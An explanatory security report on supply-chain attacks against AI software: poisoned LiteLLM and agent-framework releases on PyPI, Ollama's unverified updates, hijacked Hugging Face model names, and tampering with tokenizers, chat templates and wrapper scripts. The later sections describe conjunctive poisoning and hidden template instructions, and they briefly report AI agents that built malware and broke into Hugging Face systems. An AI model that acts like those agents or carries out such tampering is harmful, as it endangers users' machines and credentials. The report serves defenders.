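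FutureSearch also found that 1.82.8 had about six times as many downloads as any safe version during the period it studied. Of the 32,464 downloads of 1.82.8, 23,142 came from pip and 8,901 from uv, a newer installer. A larger share of the safe versions' downloads came from uv, which FutureSearch attributes to lock files. Even if PyPI's estimate is double the true figure, one install in five picked up a release less than three hours old.

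The speed matters because PyPI relies on people to notice malware. It received 13 reports about LiteLLM through its reporting feature, but the first came after 79 minutes. At 780 downloads a minute, users had downloaded the malicious versions about 60,000 times by then. A dependency cooldown would have kept these users on an older version while others found the problem.

### Packages that depended on LiteLLM

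Many people installed the malicious versions of LiteLLM only because another package required it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that require LiteLLM directly and checked which versions each one allowed.

| Versions of LiteLLM allowed | Packages | Accepted a malicious version |
|---|---|---|
| Any version | 283 | Yes |
| Any version above a minimum | 1,388 | Yes |
| A range that included 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 | 383 | Yes |
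| A range that ended earlier | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

In total, 2,054 packages, or 88%, would have accepted a malicious version. Libraries have a good reason to allow a range of versions. If one library requires exactly LiteLLM 1.80 and another requires exactly 1.81, nobody can install both in the same environment. The exact version belongs in the finished application's lock file. A lock file made before the attack would have protected an application even if every library it used allowed any version of LiteLLM.

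A library's lock file protects the people who develop the library, but pip doesn't use it when somebody else installs the library, so those users get whatever version the declared range allows. The 88% is a share of packages, not installations, so it doesn't show how many people were exposed. FutureSearch also didn't trace packages that needed LiteLLM only through another package, and these would add to the number at risk.

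### Why the official Docker image escaped

Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, even though the image runs the gateway server, the part of the library that version 1.82.7 targeted. LiteLLM says this is because the image's build takes its dependencies from a file of pinned versions and doesn't use the compromised PyPI packages. Anyone who built their own image that day with an unpinned `pip install litellm` lacked that protection.

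This was partly luck, because the credentials exposed to the malicious scanner included those for publishing container images. The attackers may have been able to replace the official image too, though LiteLLM hasn't reported any malicious image. If there had been one, pinning the Python packages inside the genuine image would not have protected people who downloaded the malicious one under a tag such as "latest".

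Telnyx, which publishes a Python package for its communications service on PyPI, was another victim of the Trivy compromise. According to PyPI, attackers used an exposed token to publish malicious versions of the package, which stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. The first report came after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and reports from people PyPI trusts triggered an automatic quarantine almost two hours later. As with LiteLLM, the malicious versions lacked authenticity. Both projects have since adopted Trusted Publishing.

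### torchtriton: the right name on the wrong index

An attacker doesn't always need a stolen token. In December 2022, PyTorch's maintainers were publishing nightly builds (automatic daily previews of the next version) on their own package index. These builds required a library called torchtriton, which the maintainers kept on the same index. They hadn't registered the name on PyPI, so someone else did and uploaded a malicious package there.

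People who installed the nightly builds told pip to search PyTorch's index as well as PyPI. According to pip's documentation, pip then collects the matching files from all the indexes, without ranking the indexes, and chooses the best match, usually the one with the highest version number. An attacker can give a package any version number, so pip installed the one on PyPI. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed the nightly builds on Linux with pip could receive this package. If a program imported it, it collected system information and private files, including SSH keys. PyTorch's stable releases weren't affected.

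Unlike in the LiteLLM case, the uploader rightfully held the package's name on PyPI, so stronger login checks there would have made no difference. The mistake was to treat the name "torchtriton" as proof that a package came from PyTorch's maintainers, when different people could hold the same name on different indexes. A lock file with the real package's hash would have made pip reject the other one. PyTorch's maintainers renamed their library "pytorch-triton" and registered a placeholder under the new name on PyPI so that nobody else could take it.

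### Microsoft's agent-framework

On 17 November 2026, somebody uploaded two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, the Python package for Microsoft's AI agent toolkit. Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC and 1.26.2 at 21:08. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* says they were removed at roughly 21:20, while Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, says they were gone by about 21:30.

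Both versions used a `.pth` file, as LiteLLM 1.82.8 had, but without the bug that crashed computers. The package is mainly a list of other packages to install, and the malicious 1.26.1 still required the genuine version 1.26.0 of the toolkit's core. Applications therefore kept working, so users had little reason to suspect anything.

The malware mostly targeted build machines and Microsoft's Azure cloud. It searched for stored passwords and tokens, including those for OpenAI and Hugging Face, and also tried to obtain new ones. Version 1.26.2 requested the short-lived identity credentials that GitHub issues to release jobs. If an organisation has set up Azure to trust such a job, these credentials can give access to its cloud account without a stored password.

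How the attacker gained the right to publish is still unknown, but the available evidence suggests a direct upload to PyPI. Read found no tag or release for 1.26.1 in Microsoft's repository and no malicious code in its main branch. The project normally publishes a ready-built wheel, a source archive and a matching core package for each version, but the attacker uploaded only a wheel for 1.26.1.

Microsoft confirmed part of this on 25 November. Taylor (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, wrote that the two versions "were uploaded to PyPI without authorization" and that the malicious code had never been in the repository, but didn't explain how the attacker got access. Eight days after the attack, Microsoft was still keeping the repository offline until it could be confident that reopening it was safe. Microsoft may not have ruled out a wider break-in, or it may just have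 been cautious.

The attacker uploaded a second malicious version, 1.26.2, after someone had already restored the package to 1.26.0, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), which relays the findings of the security company OX Security. Removing the first malicious version hadn't taken away the attacker's ability to publish. The attacker had also renamed the malicious files, so anyone searching for the first version's files would have missed the second version.

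In a similar attack earlier in the year, attackers used stolen publishing credentials to upload three malicious versions of another Microsoft package, `durabletask`, to PyPI within 35 minutes. StepSecurity found no matching tags, releases or build runs for them. Read hasn't found a link between the two incidents, so the earlier one shows only that a stolen token could plausibly explain the later one.

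The damage from agent-framework was probably far smaller than from LiteLLM. At about 41,000 downloads a week, the package would have had fewer than 200 in 45 minutes, and some of those would have been older versions. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free web service, which Read confirmed captured no more than 50 requests. The number of victims may differ, since one machine could send a request each time Python started. A single request from a build machine could also contain the credentials for an entire organisation.

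Again, the updates weren't authentic, and checking their provenance could have caught the problem. An installer that refused any version without a matching source release would have rejected the malicious versions of LiteLLM, agent-framework and `durabletask`, but pip doesn't make that check. Taylor advised pinning version 1.26.0 until Microsoft gives further guidance, and treating any machine that had installed a malicious version as compromised.

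### Ollama's updater for Windows

Some AI applications download their own updates without using pip or PyPI. Their developers have to write or choose the code that checks each update, and a mistake in that code affects every user. The Windows version of Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, had such a mistake.

CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency response team, reported that Ollama for Windows didn't verify the integrity or authenticity of the updates it downloaded. On Windows, unlike on other platforms, the program's verification function returned success for every file. The advisory lists versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 as affected by the flaw, CVE-2026-42248.

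A second flaw made the first one worse. When a server sends a file, it also sends headers, which are short lines of information about the file. According to NVD, Ollama used values from these headers to decide where to save an update, without checking them. A malicious server could therefore make Ollama save the file outside the update folder, for example in the folder of programs that Windows starts when the user logs in.

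An attacker who can answer Ollama's update request in place of the real server could exploit both flaws by sending a malicious program and a header that directs it to the startup folder. Ollama would save the program there, and its verification function would report success. Windows would then run the program at the next login. The user wouldn't have to approve anything because Ollama updates itself silently.

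The hard part for the attacker is answering in place of the real server. OSV's *CVE-2026-42248* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the missing check 7.7 out of 10 for severity. The rating assumes that the attacker is on the same or a neighbouring network, such as a shared office network, and that the attack depends on a further condition the attacker doesn't fully control. That makes the flaw harder to exploit than one that anyone on the internet can reach. But signature checks are meant to protect users when someone has got between them and the real server, or into the server itself, and Ollama's Windows users had no such check.

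Ollama's updates had no guarantee of integrity or authenticity, whereas in the PyPI cases the files were intact and only their origin was false. In practice the updates had no guarantee of freshness either, because an attacker who could supply any program could also supply an old, vulnerable version of Ollama. The PyPI users could have protected themselves with a lock file, but people whose application silently replaces itself can only turn off automatic updates, where the application allows it, and check each new installer by hand.

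## Malicious updates with valid signatures

On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's users received malicious code for the second time in seven months. In March, the attackers had bypassed the project's release process and uploaded files straight to PyPI. In October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, so a user who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong. A valid signature proves that a file hasn't changed since someone with access to the signing process signed it, but not that this person had permission to make a release or that anyone had read the code.

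### LiteLLM's new release process

LiteLLM stopped all releases for a week after the March attack. According to the release notes for *v1.83.0*, the first version published after the pause, the company completed a forensic review with the security firms Mandiant and Veria Labs and rebuilt its pipeline from scratch.

Dholakia lists the main changes. Security scans and tests now ran in isolated environments, away from the publishing credentials that the malicious scanner had stolen in March. The release job moved to a separate repository from the one where developers test their changes. Trusted Publishing replaced the stored PyPI token, and LiteLLM began signing its container images. Release tags on Docker Hub became immutable, so nobody can move a tag such as "v1.83.0" to a different image. LiteLLM planned to add build provenance later.

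By July the company had added more checks. LiteLLM's *July Townhall Updates* describes a security scan of every proposed code change and a full scan of every release. All these measures were sensible responses to the March attack, but they did not stop the next attack.

### From a leaked key to a signed release

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company's account of the October attack, begins on 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental system called the LiteLLM Agent Platform, in which AI agents wrote code changes and submitted them to GitHub. The company soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key.

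The agents needed a GitHub token to submit their changes. LiteLLM had given the platform a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation, although an account with limited rights would have been enough. The token came from GitHub's command-line tool. GitHub issues such tokens after the user completes two-factor authentication, and it doesn't require the second factor again when someone uses the token for a sensitive change.

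On 10 October an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied the token, which gave them control of every LiteLLM repository. They then added workflows to internal repositories to collect the secrets available to automated jobs, and obtained the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The security company Socket found separate evidence for this date. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) reports that such workflows ran in LiteLLM's repository 11 days before the malicious release.

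The attacker could now act as three different people. They proposed a change to the release repository to make it fetch LiteLLM's source code from somewhere else, but couldn't get the approvals the repository's rules required. So they used the owner's token to switch off the rules and pushed the change directly. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) identifies the new source as `Berri-AI/litellm`. The real repository is `BerriAI/litellm`, without the hyphen.

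A release still needed one person to start it and another to approve it. Normally the approval had to come from a special account that worked only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. But earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule so that it could publish new versions and fixes for older ones more often. Any engineer could now approve a release that another engineer had started. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it, and the pipeline then completed it automatically.

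Wang argues that the attacker could have removed the approval rule because they had the owner's token. This is probably right, since they had just switched off other protections in the same way. Wang believes that the attacker used separate accounts to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the audit log. Keeping the rule might therefore have forced the attacker to leave one more warning sign, but this would have helped only if LiteLLM noticed it. Switching off the repository's protections was already conspicuous, but the company learned of the attack only after the release was public.

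On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". Wang's account, published two days later, suggests that the controls weren't independent. The same owner's token could override the repository's rules, give access to the engineers' tokens and change who had to approve a release. Wang's account also replaces an early theory, repeated in several news reports, that the attacker had found the GitHub tokens in the logs of an exposed LiteLLM server.

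### How long version 1.107.0 was available

The malicious files appeared on three public servers. Their exposure times come from Park (2026), in the Korean-language *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*.

| Server | Available from (UTC) | Available until (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:40 | 13:23 | 1 h 43 min |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:47 | 13:51 | 2 h 4 min |
| Docker Hub | 11:47 | 14:20 | 2 h 33 min |

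LiteLLM learned of the release shortly before 13:00, about 80 minutes after it appeared on PyPI. It was almost six in the morning in California. Wang writes that removing the Docker images took longer because the company had to wake the people with access to the registry.

The March attack did not affect the official Docker image, but this time the pipeline built malicious images as well as packages. Immutable tags did not protect users who pulled version 1.107.0, because that tag was new. Users who pulled "latest", "main-latest" or "main-stable" also received the malicious image. Users who stayed on an older release tag were safe, as were enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry.

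The malware again ran whenever Python started. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that it stole passwords and access keys, including keys for model providers stored in a gateway's database, and checked every hour for more code to run. Running pip would have restarted the malware, so LiteLLM told users to delete the malicious files before installing a clean version.

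Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. That is roughly 480 a minute, compared with 780 in March. The rate may be lower because more users had pinned their versions by October, but LiteLLM's normal traffic may also have changed, and the two counts come from different organisations. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

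### Ultralytics: one attack with attestations, one without

A December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library that already used Trusted Publishing, had already shown that a project's own pipeline can publish a malicious version. One of the project's GitHub workflows inserted a pull request's branch name into a command without checking it. An attacker opened a pull request from a branch whose name contained commands, and the workflow ran them.

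Those commands altered the build cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time. When the real release job later ran, it used the altered files and built a cryptocurrency miner into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. The malicious code was never in Ultralytics' source repository, so reviewing the source would not have revealed it.

Both versions had valid attestations, which correctly linked them to Ultralytics' repository, its release workflow and a particular commit. The attestations didn't protect users, but they helped investigators see that the files had come from the real workflow. The source code at that commit was clean, so the attacker must have interfered with the build.

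Days later the attacker published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. PyPI traced them to an API token that the project's workflows could still read, probably left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing. Like LiteLLM's master key, the token was an old credential that nobody had revoked. The two versions had no attestations, so investigators could tell that the files had not come through the usual workflow. Users could have found this out the same way before installing them.

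### Would signed releases have prevented these attacks?

After the March attack on LiteLLM, several people recommended signing or related measures. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, published by the company Mozilla.ai, makes the strongest claim, recommending Trusted Publishing because "it eliminates the attack vector entirely". Brett Cannon (2026), a Python core developer, argued more modestly that attestations and lock files would have helped.

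The general argument that signed releases would prevent such attacks has three premises:

- An attacker can't use the signing process.
- The signer signs only code that someone has reviewed.
- Users reject files that have no valid signature.

If all three premises are true, users install only files that the real maintainers signed, and those files contain only reviewed code. An attacker would then have to get malicious code past the reviewers, who could still miss it. The table applies the premises to four sets of malicious releases. For March 2026, it assumes that LiteLLM had already been signing its packages, since otherwise users would have had no signed version to insist on.

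| Malicious releases | Could the attacker use the signing process? | Had anyone reviewed the malicious code? | Would rejecting unsigned files have protected users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Yes | No | No |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Not with the leftover token | No | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Possibly | No | Yes, unless the attacker had also obtained signatures |
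| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes | No | No |

#### Keeping attackers out of the signing process

Protecting a signing key isn't enough to keep attackers out. In October the attacker could start a job that used LiteLLM's key, so they didn't need a copy of it. The attacker behind the Ultralytics releases changed a file that the project's release job was going to use, then waited for the job to run.

It is less clear whether Mozilla.ai's recommendation would have prevented the March attack. Following it would have removed the stored PyPI token that the attackers stole. But if the malicious scanner had shared a job with the publishing step, it could still have requested a valid token or copied a stored signing key. Isolating the scanner was therefore at least as important as changing the type of credential.

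#### Signing only reviewed code

A signing tool signs the file it is given and can't check whether anyone has reviewed the source code behind it. Whether code is reviewed before signing depends on how the maintainers set up the pipeline, and the attacker changed that setup in October.

LiteLLM's checks on proposed changes couldn't detect code that nobody had submitted to the official repository. The image scan the company described in July looked for known vulnerabilities, not newly written malware.

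An attestation would not necessarily have revealed the false source. LiteLLM's release job ran in a separate repository called `project-releaser`. The credential that GitHub issues to a job identifies the repository where the job runs, but the job can fetch source code from anywhere. Anyone checking an attestation from this job would have seen the correct release repository and workflow, and would have had to read the workflow at that exact commit to find the wrong source address. Separating the release repository from the source repository made the release credentials harder to reach, but it also made attestations less informative.

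#### Rejecting unsigned files

The releases that the Ultralytics attacker uploaded with the leftover token had no attestations, but users could still install them because pip doesn't check attestations by default. For the same reason, attestations wouldn't have stopped users from installing the malicious LiteLLM releases in March, even if LiteLLM had been using them by then.

Users can look for simpler warning signs. A week after the March attack, Willison (2026) pointed out that malicious versions of LiteLLM and of Axios, a JavaScript library, had appeared on their package indexes without a matching release on GitHub, and suggested checking for this to spot suspicious versions. The check would have been less useful in October, because LiteLLM's official repository had a tag for version 1.107.0, which pointed to clean source code.

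Stricter signature checking would have made no difference for the October release, because an operator who verified the Docker image before using it would have seen the check pass. A lock file would have protected only operators who didn't update it while the malicious version was available.

### Approvals that need a physical device

A hardware security key keeps its secret inside a physical device and requires the owner to be present, typically to touch the device. An attacker with stolen tokens can't approve a release that requires such a key. LiteLLM's normal rule worked on this principle, and the attacker's three GitHub tokens would not have satisfied it.

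If an owner can switch the rule off with an ordinary token, an attacker who steals that token can too. Changing the rule would therefore have to require hardware approval as well, preferably from a second owner. The registry could also enforce the requirement itself, so that someone who controls the project's GitHub account couldn't turn it off.

People can also approve a malicious release by mistake. If an approver at LiteLLM had seen a request to publish version 1.107.0 from the normal release workflow, it would have looked routine, particularly in a week when the company was releasing more often than usual. To catch the attack, the approver would have had to see that the source address had changed since the last release, or at least that someone had changed the workflow without the usual approvals.

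Hardware approval also takes time and requires particular people to be available. LiteLLM relaxed its rule for this reason. Maintainers who publish several times a week, or need to release an urgent fix at night, will be tempted to do the same. Giving approval devices to several people in different time zones would reduce the pressure, but the project would have more devices to track.

### Several independent signers

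LiteLLM's relaxed approval rule was a kind of threshold, since it required two engineers. It failed because the attacker had collected three people's tokens from systems within the same organisation, so requiring a third engineer might not have helped either.

In a stronger version, three engineers would each hold a signing key on a separate hardware device, with no copy on GitHub, and users' software would require signatures from two of them. The October attacker could not then have used GitHub tokens to sign an update, and would have had to steal two devices or trick two engineers into signing.

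Tricking both engineers might not be difficult. If they sign whatever package hash the pipeline gives them without further checks, they will also sign the hash of a malicious package. Both signatures would then rely on the same pipeline. The signatures provide independent evidence only if each engineer can check that the package was built from the reviewed source code.

Users' software also has to enforce the threshold, and neither pip nor PyPI currently does this for a project's own signers.

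### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and instructions always produce exactly the same file. An outsider can then check a release without trusting the pipeline that made it, by building the package from the official source code on their own machine and comparing its hash with the published file's. If the hashes differ, either something in the build varies or someone has changed the package.

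This would very likely have exposed LiteLLM 1.107.0. Singh found that the attacker had added a line to the package's build settings that made the build tool include a folder called `cook`, which held the three malicious files. Neither the line nor the folder appears in any public commit of the official repository, so a package built from the real source would not have contained either.

However, Singh's comparison also shows why such a check can be hard to automate. The tag for version 1.107.0 pointed to a commit from 06:59 UTC. The source archive on PyPI matched a later commit, from 08:50, apart from the `cook` setting and small edits to four other files. Those small edits were harmless, and Singh found the same ones in genuine LiteLLM releases, so a strict comparison would have flagged earlier, legitimate versions too. LiteLLM would have to tag the exact commit it builds and publish every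 edit its pipeline makes before users could treat a mismatch as evidence of an attack.

Builds from the same source also vary for ordinary reasons. A tool may record the current time in a file, or list files in a different order on another machine. A different compiler version can produce different machine code. Version 1.107.0 came as seven wheels for different systems, and a full check would have required reproducing each one.

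The independent builder must not reuse anything an attacker might have altered. Rebuilding Ultralytics 8.3.41 with the same poisoned cache could have reproduced the malicious package exactly. Rebuilding it on a separate machine, with tools from a trusted source, should have produced a clean package.

Reproducible builds don't detect malicious source code. The October attacker controlled LiteLLM's official repository and could have put the malware there. Anyone who rebuilt the package from that source would then have produced a file matching the published one. But the malware would have been public, under the official tag, where automated scanners and other developers might have found it. Forcing attackers to expose their code this way helps, provided someone looks at it before most users install the release.

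### Public logs of signatures

Sigstore records signatures in a public log called Rekor. An attacker who uses the signing process leaves an entry there that they can't quietly remove. Maintainers can set up an alert for every new signature made in their project's name. If an alert arrives when no release is planned, they know something is wrong.

In October, LiteLLM took about 80 minutes to learn of the malicious release and roughly another 25 to remove it from PyPI. An alert that woke someone immediately could have cut the exposure on PyPI from 103 minutes to perhaps 25. It would have helped less on Docker Hub, where the malicious images stayed online for about 80 minutes after the company knew about them.

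A log can't prevent a release, and the entry for a malicious one can look normal. In October, the entry would have shown the usual signer and a plausible version number. Only people who knew LiteLLM's release plans could have recognised it as suspicious, and with more frequent releases they would have had more alerts about genuine releases to sort through. Logs are more reliable for working out afterwards which files an attacker signed and when.

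### LiteLLM's changes after October

LiteLLM first removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker hadn't reached. Wang writes that the company was also revoking every token for its internal systems and outside services, even those it had no evidence the attacker had taken.

On 23 October LiteLLM replaced the key that signed its Docker images. Its *Docker Image Security Guide* tells users to trust the old key only for images published before version 1.107.0. The restriction is necessary because the signature on the malicious image is still mathematically valid. If an operator checks that image against the old key without also checking the date or version, the image will pass.

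Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed new releases with Sigstore's short-lived certificates instead of a stored key, and Rekor records the signatures. There is no longer a long-lived image-signing key for an attacker to copy and use months later. Operators can require a signature from a specific workflow on the main branch of the release repository.

This change alone would probably not have stopped the October attack. LiteLLM's recommended check verifies the workflow's address and branch, but not its contents. If an attacker with an owner's token changed the workflow and ran it from the same address and branch, Sigstore would issue a certificate that passed this check. The protection still depends on who can change the release repository and approve a release.

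Users also have to turn on signature checking. On Kubernetes, they can install a controller that blocks images without the right signature. Google's Binary Authorization, a service that checks images before they run, can't verify LiteLLM's new signatures because it requires a fixed public key. Amazon's cloud doesn't verify this type of signature when it starts a container, so its customers have to add a check to their own release pipeline.

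Operators who still run older images may need to accept an older key alongside the new certificates. The Kubernetes controller admits an image if it matches any accepted signer. If an operator still accepts the key from before the October attack, the controller will also admit the malicious image of version 1.107.0.

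## Updates to model files and the code that comes with them

Package releases have version numbers, but programs usually load a model from Hugging Face by its publisher and name, such as `AIOrg/Translator_v1`, and receive whatever files that name points to at the time. If the publisher has changed the files since the last download, the program installs the update without anyone requesting it. Pinning every Python package does not prevent this.

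### Branch names and commit hashes

Each model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, which stores a set of files and their history as a series of commits. A branch name such as "main" is a mutable reference to the newest commit, while a commit hash always identifies the same one. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many programs use to load models, accepts the hash as an optional setting called `revision`:

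```python
from_pretrained("AIOrg/Translator_v1")
from_pretrained("AIOrg/Translator_v1", revision="9c41e7...")
```

Suppose 9c41e7 is the start of the hash of Monday's commit, and on Tuesday the publisher uploads a new tokenizer. On Wednesday, the first line loads Tuesday's files and the second still loads Monday's. If a stranger has taken over the name and uploaded a different repository, the first line loads the stranger's files, and the second fails because the new repository doesn't contain Monday's commit.

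### Code supplied by a model repository

Some models have a design that the Transformers library doesn't support, so their publishers put the missing Python code in the repository. The `auto_map` entry in the model's `config.json` specifies which files to use. Transformers runs them only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. This option is off by default, but these models won't load without it. Once it is on, anyone who can change the repository can run code with the permissions of the program that loads the model.

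An attack in November 2026 used this option. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account uploaded a fake Llama model whose Python files stole passwords and keys. The code ran before Transformers read any weights, so the attacker didn't need to supply them. A later model from the same attacker had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it.

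The security company JFrog traced the attack to an AI agent, which had leaked its own credentials by running the first model on its machine 14 seconds after the upload. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the malware had sent back data from a real victim.

A commit hash fixes the version of any code in the model's own repository. But `auto_map` can also point to code in a different repository, and Transformers takes that code from the other repository's main branch unless the operator also sets `code_revision`. An operator who sets only `revision` may therefore have fixed the weights but not the code.

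Attackers can also ask users to run the code. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository Open OSS Privacy Filter* describes a repository that copied a legitimate project and included instructions telling users to start a script called `loader.py`. One function in the script had a name that suggested an integrity check, but it downloaded a command from the internet and ran it.

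### When a publisher or the hub is compromised

Anyone who has a publisher's access token with write permission can upload a new commit to the main branch. The malware in Microsoft's `agent-framework` Python package searched for Hugging Face tokens, which an attacker could use to upload malicious models. Programs that load those models by name would receive the attacker's files the next time they downloaded the models.

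An attacker could also get in through the hub. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in July an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's production infrastructure and accessed internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the intruders did obtain write permissions, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that had reached users.

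A commit hash protects well against a compromised publisher account, because the attacker's new commit has a different hash. It may not protect against a compromised hub, because the hub itself looks up and sends the files for a given commit. Against a compromised hub, operators would need file hashes they had recorded earlier or a signature the publisher had made outside the hub.

### Deleted account names

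Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a Hugging Face user deleted their account, the account name became available again. A stranger could register it and upload a malicious model under an old model's name. Programs that still referred to the old model could then download the malicious one.

If the owner deleted the model along with the account, programs that load it fail, so their operators have a reason to replace it. Owners may instead transfer a model to another account before deleting the old account, for example after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working. The redirect stops when a stranger registers the old account name and uploads a model under the old model name. Programs that still use the old name then load the stranger's files, and their operators may never have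 seen an error.

Unit 42 tested this on two cloud platforms that offer models from Hugging Face:

- **Google Vertex AI.** The researchers found several models that Google still listed as verified for deployment, although the publishers' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the names and uploaded a model that connected back to their own server. When they deployed it, they gained access to the container running the model, which had only limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.
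- **Microsoft Azure AI Foundry.** The same method worked here and gave the researchers the permissions of the Azure endpoint serving the model. An attacker could use those as a starting point for reaching more of the customer's Azure environment.

Unit 42's researchers removed the malicious code after each test. They also searched GitHub and found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that referred to models whose names a stranger could register. The number of programs at risk is harder to judge, because these names appeared in documentation and example notebooks as well as in default settings, and a name in a comment does no harm until somebody uses it.

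Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. That should stop most attacks of this kind on the platform, but an attacker who registers a name within hours of its deletion might succeed before the next scan. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it reports no specific change by either company and says the risk remains.

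Operators can protect themselves by loading models by commit hash, or by keeping their own checked copies. A private copy also keeps working if the publisher deletes the original. Unit 42 recommends searching source code for model names too, because a forgotten default setting can load a model.

### The conversion service

In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* described a way to tamper with models through one of Hugging Face's own security tools. Some older model formats can run code when a program opens them. Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, that stores only the weights, and ran a service to convert older files. Anyone could enter the name of any public repository, and the service would convert its model. A bot called SFconvertbot then sent the owner a pull request with the new file.

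The service had to open the old files to convert them, so a malicious model could run code inside it. HiddenLayer first confirmed this on a local copy. It then submitted a test model to the real service, which created a pull request as usual, and used the model to make the service contact a server HiddenLayer controlled. The converter rejected a new file if its size differed from the original by more than 1%, but malicious code already running in the service could disable this check.

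The bot's access token was in the same environment. An attacker could probably have copied it and used it to send pull requests to any repository as the bot. HiddenLayer didn't take the token. In a separate imitation of the service, the researchers found that their changes to the program were still there after they reloaded the page, so an attacker might have been able to alter other people's models as the service converted them.

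Model owners had little reason to refuse a pull request from an official bot that offered a security improvement, and they couldn't tell what had changed by reading a file of numbers. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and both Google and Microsoft had accepted some of its changes. HiddenLayer showed that an attack was possible, not that one had happened, and it found no sign of tampering in the Google model it used as an example.

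HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could close the service or add safeguards. HiddenLayer didn't report what Hugging Face did next, so its findings from February 2024 may not apply to the service today. Even a complete fix wouldn't restore files the bot had already changed, and HiddenLayer advised owners to check their own repositories. An owner who still has the original weights can load both versions in an isolated environment and compare their values.

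### Harm outside the weights

Even if a safetensors file is clean, another file in the same bundle, such as the tokenizer, can change what the model does. A language model produces a series of numbers, and the tokenizer's vocabulary translates each number into a piece of text. *Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) shows the effect of changing a single entry in the vocabulary of Phi-4, a Microsoft model.

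In one test, Divyanshu replaced the text for `ls`, a command that lists files, with a command that deletes one. Asking the model to list a folder then led to a deletion. In another test, an altered vocabulary entry sent web addresses in the model's output through the attacker's server. The model's weights and the numbers it output were unchanged, so hashing or scanning the weights would reveal nothing. Fine-tuning (training a finished model further) wouldn't remove the change either, because it normally reuses the same vocabulary.

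NVIDIA had earlier warned that tokenizer files are plain text that people can easily edit, and that programs often load them from Hugging Face without the user noticing.

Chat templates carry a similar risk. A template arranges the developer's instructions and the user's messages into the text the model reads. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* explains that a template takes effect every time the model runs, so an instruction hidden in one can influence every conversation. Splunk studied templates in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and template into one file and is popular for running models on personal computers.

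Attackers have tried this on the public hub. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a researcher's scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November. Among the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, the scan found five malicious ones, containing altered chat templates and a hidden Windows program. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. Five is a very small number, but the scan could find only the kinds of tampering that the researcher looked for.

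### Conjunctive poisoning

An attacker can also divide the harmful behaviour between two files so that neither looks suspicious alone. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested this with a wrapper and a metadata file. The wrapper is a script that builds the prompt and formats the model's answer, and the metadata file contains its settings. The attack works as follows:

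1. The attacker hides a short marker in the wrapper.
2. The attacker calculates two values and stores them in the metadata. One is a keyed hash of the marker, which nobody can reproduce without a secret key. The other is an ordinary hash of the wrapper, ignoring comments and spacing.
3. Each time the model answers, the wrapper calculates both values again. If both match the metadata, it changes the answer. Otherwise it returns the answer unaltered.

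In symbols, with *W* for the wrapper, *k* for the secret key and *N* for the step that removes comments and extra spaces, the wrapper changes the answer only if

HMAC*ₖ*(marker) = *a* and SHA256(*N*(*W*)) = *h*,

where *a* and *h* are the two values in the metadata. HMAC is the keyed hash and SHA256 the ordinary one. Someone who reads the metadata sees only two hashes, which are common in such files. Someone who edits the wrapper to investigate it changes its hash, so the attack switches off.

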